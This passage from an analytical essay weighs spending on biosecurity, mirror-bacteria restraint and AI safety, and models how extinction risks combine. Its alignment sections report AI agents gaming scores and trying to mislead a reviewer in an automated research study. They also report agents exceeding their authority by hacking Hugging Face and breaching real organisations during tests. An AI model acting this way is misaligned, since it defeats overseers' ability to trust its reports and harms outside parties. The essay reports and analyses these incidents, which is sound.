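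If future generations count for little, the answer depends on whose estimate of the risk is right. Rich countries typically consider a medical treatment good value if it costs less than about $100,000 per life-year. With a 5% discount rate, the health programme meets that standard only if the chance of extinction is above roughly 1 in 400,000 a year. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than a hundred times that threshold. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% by 2100 is equivalent to about half the threshold, so on their view a government that cared mainly about the near future should spend the money on healthcare instead.

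These results can't be more reliable than the guesses they are based on. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the 1 in 10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary", and the assumption that health systems would remove 1% of the extinction risk isn't based on data either. If they removed only 0.1%, every cost in the table would be ten times higher.

The calculation also leaves out the ordinary pandemics that the programme would prevent, which are probably the best reason to pay for it. The World Bank expects the programme to reduce these pandemics by a fifth, a cut that Shulman and Thornley valued at up to $32 billion a year for the United States alone. The programme costs the world an average of $2.5 billion a year, so if both estimates are right, American savings could be about twelve times the total cost.

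The programme looks much less attractive for a foundation that cares only about extinction. Even on Ord's estimate, it would cost $250 billion and remove about 0.03 percentage points of risk. Such a foundation should look for cheaper measures aimed at the worst cases, such as a stronger weapons treaty or universal DNA screening, and leave hospitals to governments.

### Holding back from mirror-image bacteria

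Biologists are trying to stop one danger, mirror bacteria, before anyone can create it. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution can't produce one because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but scientists might eventually be able to.

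In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should. Several of them had themselves hoped to create such an organism one day. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, reason as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they would probably respond weakly to a mirror bacterium. In experiments, mirror proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies.
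2. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many predators might be unable to eat them.
3. Many environments, including the bodies of animals, contain enough nutrients without any handedness for common kinds of bacteria to grow.
4. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

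They say they can't rule this out, but they don't claim it would happen. Most of them were sceptical at first. They considered making the bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard, and somebody else could remove it. Antibiotics and resistant crops might protect some places but could not clear the bacteria from the world's ecosystems. The benefits look small compared with these risks, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules for medicine without a living cell.

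Adamala and colleagues recommend that funders refuse to support work aimed at mirror bacteria, and that governments consider laws against creating them. They also want to prevent anyone from making certain components, such as a complete mirror genome. They would not restrict most research on individual mirror molecules.

The response was unusually quick. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as their team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life after a meeting at Asilomar, California, that February. Conferences followed, including one in Singapore in September 2026. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) urged American policymakers to start work on legislation and treaties now because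 both take so long. Yet in October, The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* still called for global rules and screening of DNA and RNA orders.

This restraint required little sacrifice. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found only two relevant American grants, made in 2019 and worth nearly $4 million in total. The people who gave up the goal were among those best able to pursue it, but nobody was close to success. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that the technology is ten to 30 years away, so voluntary restraint has not yet been seriously tested. Homeland Security Newswire's summary of the strategy, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, notes that somebody might still try because they reject the warnings, trust their own safeguards or want a weapon.

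The danger is also unproven. British scientific advisers have noted that reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect cells in some ways, according to a Russian-language article, kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The US National Academies held a workshop on the subject, but at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that works with the scientists who raised the alarm. Their published record of the workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), reports a discussion rather than a consensus verdict.

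Even so, it seems right to hold back, because losing a few grants and a speculative way to make drugs matters much less than avoiding a possible catastrophe that nobody could reverse. This argument is weaker for APM and AI, which promise much larger benefits. Regulators could also draw a fairly clear line at a complete mirror genome, whereas APM might develop out of protein engineering that medicine needs.

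The American strategy's summary warns that mirror life may give few reliable early signs, and that by the time an experiment first succeeds, it could be too late for any defence. This also raises a problem for those who would only monitor APM for now, because their case assumes a long warning and a first machine that people can still control. Anyone who doubts either assumption should want rules for APM earlier.

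### Progress in alignment research

Technical research on rogue AI includes "alignment", which means making systems keep to the aims people give them. Some of the best evidence that effort on alignment achieves something comes from an August 2026 experiment that used AI systems as the researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and reported it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

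They chose ten alignment failures, among them deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for a training method that would reduce it. Each agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train a small AI model for about 30 minutes, and get back a score. The agents shared their results and kept working for up to 48 hours.

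The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

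The winning methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training.

The comparison with people favors the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the comparison as direct. But the agents can be useful without beating good researchers. If they can try hundreds of plausible methods cheaply, people can spend their time on the most promising ones.

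A smaller experiment is closer to the problem companies will face, aligning a new model with the help of an older one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. This suggests that a model can help align its successor, at least when the successor is only slightly more capable.

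How much these results could reduce the risk from rogue AI depends on how much of that risk comes from failures that people can already measure. If such failures account for 20% of the risk and new methods eliminate half of them, the total risk falls by 10%, but if they account for 1%, it falls by 0.5%. The agents needed a test to work on, and Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

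A monitor also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that checked its proposals. None of the cheating produced a winning method. Cheating would be a much bigger problem if the agents were better at hiding it, because a company might then rely on a faulty method to make its next model safe.

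Making each agent safe may not be enough either. Another study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

The most capable models of 2026 had gone through their makers' alignment training, and some still did things nobody had authorised. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

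Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

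None of these incidents fits the definition of rogue AI, because people could still stop the systems. People were also partly at fault for leaving real targets within reach of agents told to practise hacking. But the incidents are evidence against the view that alignment is nearly solved, since both companies had strong commercial reasons to keep their models within bounds and plenty of money to spend on it.

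More research may still be useful despite these incidents. They show how large the remaining problem is, whereas tractability depends on how much of it extra work would remove. The incidents also gave researchers real failures to study. OpenAI found the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so testing worked in that case. The main worry is that a more capable system might behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and the company would find out too late.

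### The rules on AI

Rules could lower the risk by making every company test its models and fix the problems it finds. A company that delays a model voluntarily falls behind its rivals, but it falls behind much less if they have to meet the same standard.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists loss of control among the risks to assess. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI will now begin in December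 2027 and August 2028.

The Act does not cover research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. This could be a serious gap in protection against rogue AI, because a company may run its most capable systems internally for months before it sells them, and the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test.

California's law, in force since January 2026, fills some of that gap. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical incidents and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for the largest AI companies. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developer registration starts in November 2026.

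At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord in September 2026 that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press called it a promise to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Outside auditors could help if they have full access and can publish unfavorable findings. But a company that broke its promise would face no legal penalty, and it would be most tempted to break it when a rival was about to overtake it.

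It is too early to know whether any of these rules reduce the risk. Their shared weakness is that they mostly require companies to assess dangers and follow plans, without setting a standard for how safe a model has to be. Regulators can't easily set that standard until researchers know how to measure safety, so a government that pays for better tests may also make its laws more effective.

### Whether biology is more tractable

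The evidence so far seems to favour work on biology, as the critics of *The Precipice* argued. Each of the main defences blocks a known step in an outbreak, and the remaining work is largely to persuade governments to pay for equipment, pass laws and cooperate. In AI, nobody knows which training methods would be enough for a system far more capable than today's, or which test would prove that they were enough.

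This argument has two weaknesses. First, most knowledge about pandemics comes from natural diseases, while the pathogens most likely to cause extinction are those designed to defeat the usual defences. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore expect stronger health systems to prevent a fifth of ordinary pandemics but remove only a hundredth of the extinction risk. Second, practical problems can be very hard to solve. Meeting the international health regulations required no scientific breakthrough, but in 2014 only a third of countries reported doing so.

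A defender of AI research can also reply that when we don't know how hard a problem is, large gains remain possible. Suppose that doubling the effort on biology would certainly remove 5% of its risk. For AI, suppose there is a 50% chance that doubling the effort achieves nothing, a 30% chance that it removes 5% of the risk and a 20% chance that it removes 25%. The expected reduction for AI is 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 25%, or 6.5%. In this example, AI is more tractable on average, even though there is a 50% chance that the extra effort achieves nothing.

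The reply is sound but incomplete, because uncertainty about the work includes the chance that it does harm. An alignment method that makes a model more obedient also makes it more useful, so companies may deploy it sooner and in riskier jobs. If the work actually raised the risk by 10% in half of the cases where it is assumed to achieve nothing, the expected reduction would fall to 4%, and biology would become the better choice. Research on dangerous pathogens can also cause the accident it was meant to prevent, but respirators and air filters carry little risk of this kind.

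Current spending also affects how much good an extra dollar does. On the rough figures given earlier, an extra dollar would do as much good in biology as in AI only if biology were ten times as tractable. But if only a tenth of American biosecurity money helps against the worst pandemics, any advantage in tractability would make biology the better use of that dollar.

A funder may do better by comparing individual projects. Universal DNA screening could easily be a better use of money than an alignment project that nobody can test, as could a cheap search for ways to reduce AI deception compared with another general hospital programme.

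| Field | Lever | Evidence that it works | Main obstacle | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered biology | Screening DNA orders | Blocks a known step, but nobody can count the attacks it prevents | Companies that don't screen | No reliable total |
| Engineered biology | Biological Weapons Convention | Mixed, since the Soviet programme continued until 1992 | No inspectors | Under $1 million a year for the support unit in 2017 |
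| Engineered biology | Respirators and early detection | Fairly strong in principle, and doesn't depend on knowing the pathogen | Governments must prepare early and act on alarms | $2.5 billion for respirators in the invented example; detection not included |
| Engineered biology | Stronger health systems | World Bank expects at least 20% fewer pandemics; Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume 1% less extinction risk | Political will | $250 billion over a century |
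| Engineered biology | Restraint on mirror bacteria | Known research had stopped by 2025 | Restraint is mostly voluntary | Very little so far |
| Rogue AI | Technical research | Chen and colleagues reduced ten measurable failures, but released models still exceed their authority | No tests for unknown failures | About $960 in agent time per failure in that study; perhaps $1 billion a year for the whole field |
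| Rogue AI | Rules | Too early to tell | No agreed standard of safety | Mainly compliance and delay, with no reliable total |

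## How the risks combine

Preventing an engineered pandemic would do people little good if a rogue AI killed them all a year later. The comparisons so far have ignored this by treating a one-percentage-point cut in one risk as equally valuable whatever the other risks were. Background risk is the danger that remains from the other risks when people reduce one of them. Economists and philosophers have modelled its effect in ways that seem to conflict. In one model, background risk makes cutting the largest risk by a percentage point slightly more valuable than cutting any other by the same amount. In another, it makes averting each catastrophe more valuable, yet averting all of them can still be a mistake. In a third, a high level of risk lowers the value of existential-risk work in general.

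### Surviving every risk

Suppose the risks are independent, so that one catastrophe is no more or less likely because of another. Humanity's chance of surviving all of them is then a product:

chance of survival = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃)

With the earlier invented figures of 10% for AI, 3% for biology and 0.5% for nanotechnology, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.995, or 86.9%. The total risk is 13.1%, slightly less than the sum of the three, because adding them double-counts cases in which more than one would cause extinction.

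If a grant takes d off the first risk, the first factor rises from 1 − r₁ to 1 − r₁ + d and the others stay the same. The chance of survival is therefore multiplied by

(1 − r₁ + d) ÷ (1 − r₁) = 1 + d ÷ (1 − r₁)

The value of reducing a risk of size r by one percentage point is proportional to 1/(1 − r), so it is larger for larger risks. Reducing one risk makes no difference if another kills everybody anyway. The benefit of making AI safer can be lost only to the smaller risks from biology and nanotechnology, while the benefit of making nanotechnology safer can be lost to the 10% risk from AI.

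At these levels of risk, the difference is small. Reducing AI's 10% risk is worth 1/0.9, or 1.11, per percentage point, about 11% more than the 1/0.995, or 1.005, for nanotechnology's 0.5% risk. In the invented example, the next unit of effort did five times as much good in nanotechnology as in AI. Allowing for background risk reduces that to about four and a half times, so nanotechnology still comes first.

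The difference is much bigger when a risk is close to certain. A point off a 90% risk is worth 1/0.1, or 10, which is nine times as much as a point off a 10% risk. Anyone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everybody therefore has a reason to work on AI besides the size of the risk, because almost nothing else they could prevent would matter if AI killed everyone anyway.

Work on one risk also makes work on the others more valuable, because the chances of surviving each risk are multiplied together. Eliminating the 3% risk from biology raises the chance of surviving both AI and biology by 2.7 percentage points if the 10% risk from AI remains, and by 3 points if that risk has already been eliminated. By contrast, in Shulman and Thornley's example, safer research and better detection each made the other less useful because both defended against the same pandemic.

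### An experiment on dividing a budget

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) tested whether people allow for this. They first worked out the best way to divide a fixed budget when each dollar spent on a risk lowers it by a constant amount. Their method gives each risk a ratio, which is the chance of surviving it divided by how much the whole budget would reduce it. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it matches the next lowest, the two risks should share the money so that their ratios stay equal.

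For example, suppose three disasters have chances of 80%, 50% and 40%, and a budget of $100 million, spent entirely on one disaster, could cut the first by 40 percentage points, the second by 40 or the third by 20. Dividing the chance of avoiding each disaster by the cut the full budget could make gives ratios of 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and 0.6/0.2 = 3. The first $75 million should go to the first disaster, which raises its ratio to 1.25, and the remaining $25 million should be split equally between the first two. This raises the chance of surviving all three from 6% to about 18%, while splitting the whole budget into equal thirds would raise it to only about 14%.

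In the main experiment, 783 Americans each solved six problems of this kind, drawn from a set of 120. They imagined running an organisation with $100 million to spend on three risks, and tried to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened. They spread the money more evenly than they should have. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 if one risk gets everything and about 1.10 if all three get the same. The participants' allocations averaged 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations.

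Part of that gap may come from averaging. The comparison seems to use the participants' mean allocation for each problem, and if half of them put everything on one risk and half put everything on another, the mean is an even split that nobody chose. But averaging can't explain the whole gap, because the participants also gave too little extra money to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive, although they rightly gave more to risks that money would reduce a lot.

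Elga and colleagues checked whether participants had misunderstood the task and tried to maximise the sum of the three survival chances instead of their product. Someone doing that would put all the money on the risk it reduced most, and the participants didn't. Their choices better fit a rule of thumb in which the chance of survival and the effect of spending count separately. They gave the effect of spending nearly as much weight as the best allocations required, but gave the chance of survival only about a quarter of the required weight.

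A second experiment, with 1,289 new participants who passed its checks, presented the same problems in terms of the chance of avoiding each disaster. Some participants also saw the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance, which nearly gave them the crucial comparison. Neither version noticeably improved participants' choices. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, so they don't have to combine the separate risks in their heads.

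This seems sensible, but the mistake probably matters little in practice. The experiment's survival chances ranged from 1% to 99%, so humanity was very unlikely to survive in many of its scenarios. When Elga described the study online, a commenter calculated that humanity's chance of survival in the illustrated problem was less than 0.1% before any spending. He argued that if each risk is at most 10%, a funder can just add up the reductions in risk. Elga largely agreed. He calculated that a small improvement to a 90% chance of surviving one risk does 10% more good than the same improvement to a 99% chance of surviving another, or about 24% more if the lower chance is 80%. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty about the size of the risks.

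People may make a related mistake at lower levels of risk. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds for money, with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance in each round of losing all their earnings and having to stop. They could make a small payment to halve the current round's risk, and another to halve it again. They paid too much to reduce the small risks and too little to reduce the larger ones, so they lost everything more often than they would have with the best strategy. These players were protecting their own winnings from one danger at a time, so the result is only indirect evidence about how a foundation would divide a budget.

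### When averting catastrophes is expensive

Economists have studied a different problem, in which catastrophes make people poorer instead of killing everyone, and preventing them costs a noticeable share of society's consumption. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) define a society's willingness to pay as the largest fraction of its consumption that it would permanently give up to avert a catastrophe. They express the cost of averting it as a permanent tax on consumption. If there were only one catastrophe, society should avert it whenever its willingness to pay exceeded the tax.

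This test can fail when there are two catastrophes. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, two future catastrophes will each halve consumption unless society averts them. If only one existed, society would give up 33% of its consumption to avert it. The threat of the second raises this to 40%, because people who expect to be poorer have more need of what they can save. But society would give up only 60% to avert both, not 80%, because each further sacrifice hurts more when people have already given up a lot. If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, either project passes the test by itself, but society does best to avert just one.

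How much more a sacrifice hurts depends on η (eta), Martin and Pindyck's measure of risk aversion. At η = 2, for example, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them. If w is the willingness to pay to avert a catastrophe and τ (tau) is the tax that would pay for it, the benefit B and cost K in terms of welfare are:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

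In these units, the benefits of averting several catastrophes add, while the costs multiply. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest score:

score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

Doing nothing scores 1. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three catastrophes and η = 2. Averting the first would be worth half of consumption and cost a third of it, so B is 1 and K is 0.5. Averting either of the other two would be worth three-eighths of consumption and cost a fifth, so B is 0.6 and K is 0.25.

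| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| Second only | 1.6 ÷ 1.25 | 1.28 |
| First and second | 2.6 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25) | 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |
| Second and third | 2.2 ÷ (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |

The best plan is to avert the second and third catastrophes and leave the first alone, even though society should choose the first if it could avert only one. A planner who started with the first, as the worst-first rule might suggest, would miss this plan. They would add the second and then stop, because adding the third lowers the score from 1.39 to 1.37.

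Starting with the highest ratio of benefit to cost doesn't always work, though it would here, where B/K is 2.4 for the second and third catastrophes and 2 for the first. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, one catastrophe has a B of 8 and a K of 0.4, and the other has a B of 36 and a K of 4. The first has the higher ratio, 20 against 9, but averting only the first scores 6.4, while averting only the second scores 7.4. Martin and Pindyck know of no simple rule that always works, so a planner has to compare every combination.

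The difficulty also arises with small catastrophes. Suppose there are many of them, and averting each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. At η = 2, society should stop after averting about 17, even though averting any of the rest would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. At η = 4, it should stop after about six.

### Seven catastrophes

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven actual dangers. They call the numbers speculative and largely illustrative, especially for terrorism and pandemics.

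| Catastrophe | Average number per year | Cost of averting (% of consumption) | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Avert? | Willingness to pay, η = 4 | Avert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 2% | 15.9% | Yes | 30.9% | Yes |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 4% | 4.8% | No | 18.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 8.6% | Yes | 14.1% | Yes |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 4.7% | Yes | 7.9% | No |
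| Floods | 0.17 | 2% | 6.1% | Yes | 9.6% | Yes |
| Storms | 0.14 | 2% | 5.1% | Yes | 8.2% | No |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1.1% | No | 2.0% | No |

Taken alone, each of the seven projects in the table is worth more than it costs, but carrying out all seven would be a mistake. Society should avert bioterrorism at η = 2 but not at η = 4, even though it would pay more to avert it at η = 4. A higher η means more risk aversion, and more risk-averse people care much more about rare but very severe disasters such as a climate catastrophe. Once they have paid to avert those, they can less easily afford the further 3% that averting bioterrorism would cost.

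### Why this matters little to a single donor

The catastrophes in Martin and Pindyck's model reduce consumption and can recur, so somebody must survive each one. Martin and Pindyck account for deaths by treating the loss of a given share of the population as equivalent to a fall in consumption at least five times as large. This method can't be extended to extinction because, when η is above 1, losing all consumption is infinitely bad in their formula, and society would pay almost anything to avoid even a tiny chance of it.

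The ordinary test also works under some assumptions. If utility is logarithmic (η = 1), so that a 10% cut in consumption hurts a rich person exactly as much as a poor one, society should avert every catastrophe for which its willingness to pay exceeds the cost of averting it. The same is true if the catastrophes and the costs of averting them change the rate of economic growth instead of the level of consumption.

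The result depends above all on projects being large relative to the economy, individually or in total. A $10 million grant is less than a ten-millionth of annual world output, and it doesn't make anybody noticeably poorer, so it can't make the next grant harder to afford. Even Shulman and Thornley's whole package, at up to $40 billion a year, would cost less than 0.2% of American output, while the cheapest project in the table costs 1% of consumption.

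A government that took the risk from AI very seriously might spend much more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that an ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even at the low estimates of about 1% that it attributes to the AI scientist Yann LeCun. This figure measures the value of complete safety rather than its cost, and no one knows how to buy complete safety at any price. But if a society did buy it, Martin and Pindyck's rule would require the next project to satisfy B/K > 1 + B₁, where B₁ is the benefit of the first one. At η = 2, giving up 10% corresponds to a B₁ of 0.11, so the next project's benefit would have to exceed its cost by 11%. Most proposals for pandemics claim a much bigger margin.

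### The same risk every century

The philosopher David Thorstad asks how long humanity would last if we prevented this century's catastrophe. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that people overvalue existential-risk work partly because they ignore background risk. He develops the point in *High risk, low reward*, using a model from Ord.

Suppose each century of human life has the same value v, humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century, and extinction ends all value. The expected value of the future is then:

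v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival secures this century and gives humanity the same prospects at the start of the next, which together are worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The value of the action is therefore:

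fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, and so is halving a 2% risk, because when the risk is higher, the action prevents a likelier disaster but saves a shorter future. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century. That is an enormous amount of good, but far less than the astronomical amounts some philosophers claim for work on existential risk.

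If effort removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, the work is worth less when the risk is higher. Cutting a 20% risk by one point is worth a twentieth of a century, whereas cutting a 0.2% risk by a tenth of a point is worth half a century, or a hundred times more per point.

Thorstad also tries more hopeful assumptions, and under each of them, reducing risk is worth less when the risk is higher. If each century is better than the last, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 50 centuries like the present one when the risk is 0.2%, but only half a century when it is 20%. If every century is instead equally valuable, an action that cuts the risk by 10% in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century at a 20% risk.

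### Why the ranking survives

In Thorstad's result, f is a fraction of the total risk, so halving the risk from AI is worth more than halving the smaller risk from nanotechnology. With the invented figures, halving the 10% risk from AI removes about 37% of the total and is worth 0.37v. Halving the 0.5% risk from nanotechnology removes less than 2% of the total and is worth less than 0.02v. The level of risk cancels when one compares a dangerous world with a safe one, not when one compares risks of different sizes in the same world.

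Work on any of this century's existential risks protects the same future, which is worth v/r. That value cancels when a foundation compares AI, biology and nanotechnology, as does Posner's estimate of the cost of extinction. The foundation can therefore divide its budget among the three without settling whether Thorstad is right, but it would need to settle that if it might spend the money on malaria instead.

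The order can change if the work has other benefits, as biosecurity does when it prevents ordinary epidemics. These benefits count for more when the far future is worth less, so Thorstad's model somewhat favours biosecurity over AI. He also accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for the sake of people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley argue.

### The time of perils

Those who think the risk is high and reducing it has astronomical value can reply that the danger won't last. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a time of perils after they gain the power to destroy themselves, and that those that survive it become fairly safe. If he is right, saving humanity this century could secure a very long future.

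Thorstad works out when the reply succeeds. Let the risk be r per century for N centuries, including this one, and much lower after that. If V is the value of the safe future that follows, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V

The first part is always worth less than one century. The second part is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of safety, and it can be very large. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in a 20% risk, measured in centuries like the present one.

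| Risk per century after the perils | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Making this century safer helps much only if the period of high risk is short and the centuries after it are almost completely safe. After 50 centuries at a 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of still being alive, so making the first century safer hardly helps. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive, but if it lasts a year, the person would do better to enjoy the time left.

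Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. Technology has made the present dangerous, so without some further reason, one might expect more powerful technology to make the future more dangerous. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks their accounts lack detail. He argues that even if nations acted together for everyone's benefit, the government of a country with 5% of the world's people would have only 20 times as many people to protect, far too small an increase to produce the fall in risk that the argument needs.

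Thorstad thinks the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a better argument. As societies get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can drive the risk towards zero. But the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas rogue AI and engineered pathogens come from new technology, which safety research can also produce. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, and so many people worry about existential risk because they think governments don't.

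Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth. He sets aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing the other risks, because it raises too many separate questions.

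Thorstad's objections show that nobody should be confident in the hypothesis, but its defenders only need it to have some reasonable chance of being true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the perils last two centuries and are followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. That possibility alone makes a 10% cut in this century's risk worth 16 centuries. Thorstad would have to argue that the chance is far smaller, and the weakness of three arguments for the hypothesis doesn't establish that. Most of the value of reducing risk would then come from a scenario that may be unlikely, and some people are uncomfortable spending money on that basis.

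### Which assumption separates the models

The models differ mainly in whether they assume people survive the other catastrophes. In Martin and Pindyck's model, the survivors are poorer and value what they have left more highly, which is why background risk raised the willingness to pay from 33% to 40%. If the other catastrophe were certain extinction instead, averting the first one would do nothing for the future. In the product model and Thorstad's, nobody survives the other catastrophes, so background risk lowers the value of reducing any one risk.

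The product model and Thorstad's differ in how long the risk lasts. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes shows how much this matters by comparing the value of halving a 50% extinction risk with that of halving a 1% risk. If humanity faces the danger once and gets a fixed reward for surviving, halving the 50% risk is 50 times better, because it adds 25 percentage points to the chance of survival instead of half a point. But if these are yearly risks that continue until extinction, permanently halving them adds two years to humanity's expected lifespan in the 50% case and 100 years in the 1% case.

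A foundation choosing between AI, biology and nanotechnology is in the first situation, because the three threaten the same people over the same period. It can use the product model, or add up the risk reductions if the risks are about as small as Ord thinks. A government also has to deal with catastrophes that people would survive, so Martin and Pindyck's warning could matter for its whole programme.

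### Actions that lower two risks at once

Some actions reduce more than one risk. If an action takes d₁ off one risk and d₂ off another, and the risks are independent, the chance of surviving both rises by:

d₁(1 − r₂) + d₂(1 − r₁) + d₁d₂

If the two risks are independent, cutting AI risk from 10% to 9% and biology risk from 3% to 2% raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 0.97 + 0.90 + 0.01, or 1.88 percentage points. At these levels, a funder loses little accuracy by adding the two reductions together.

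Counting only one of them is a much bigger mistake. Suppose again that engineered pandemics are a 3% risk, and that a rogue AI causes one percentage point of it. A defence that halved the danger from every engineered pathogen would remove 1.5 points. If the funder lists AI-made pandemics under AI, the biology team may credit the defence with only one point and reject it. But a rogue AI that failed with a pathogen might try something else. If that worked half the time, the defence would remove 1.25 points from the total risk instead of 1.5.

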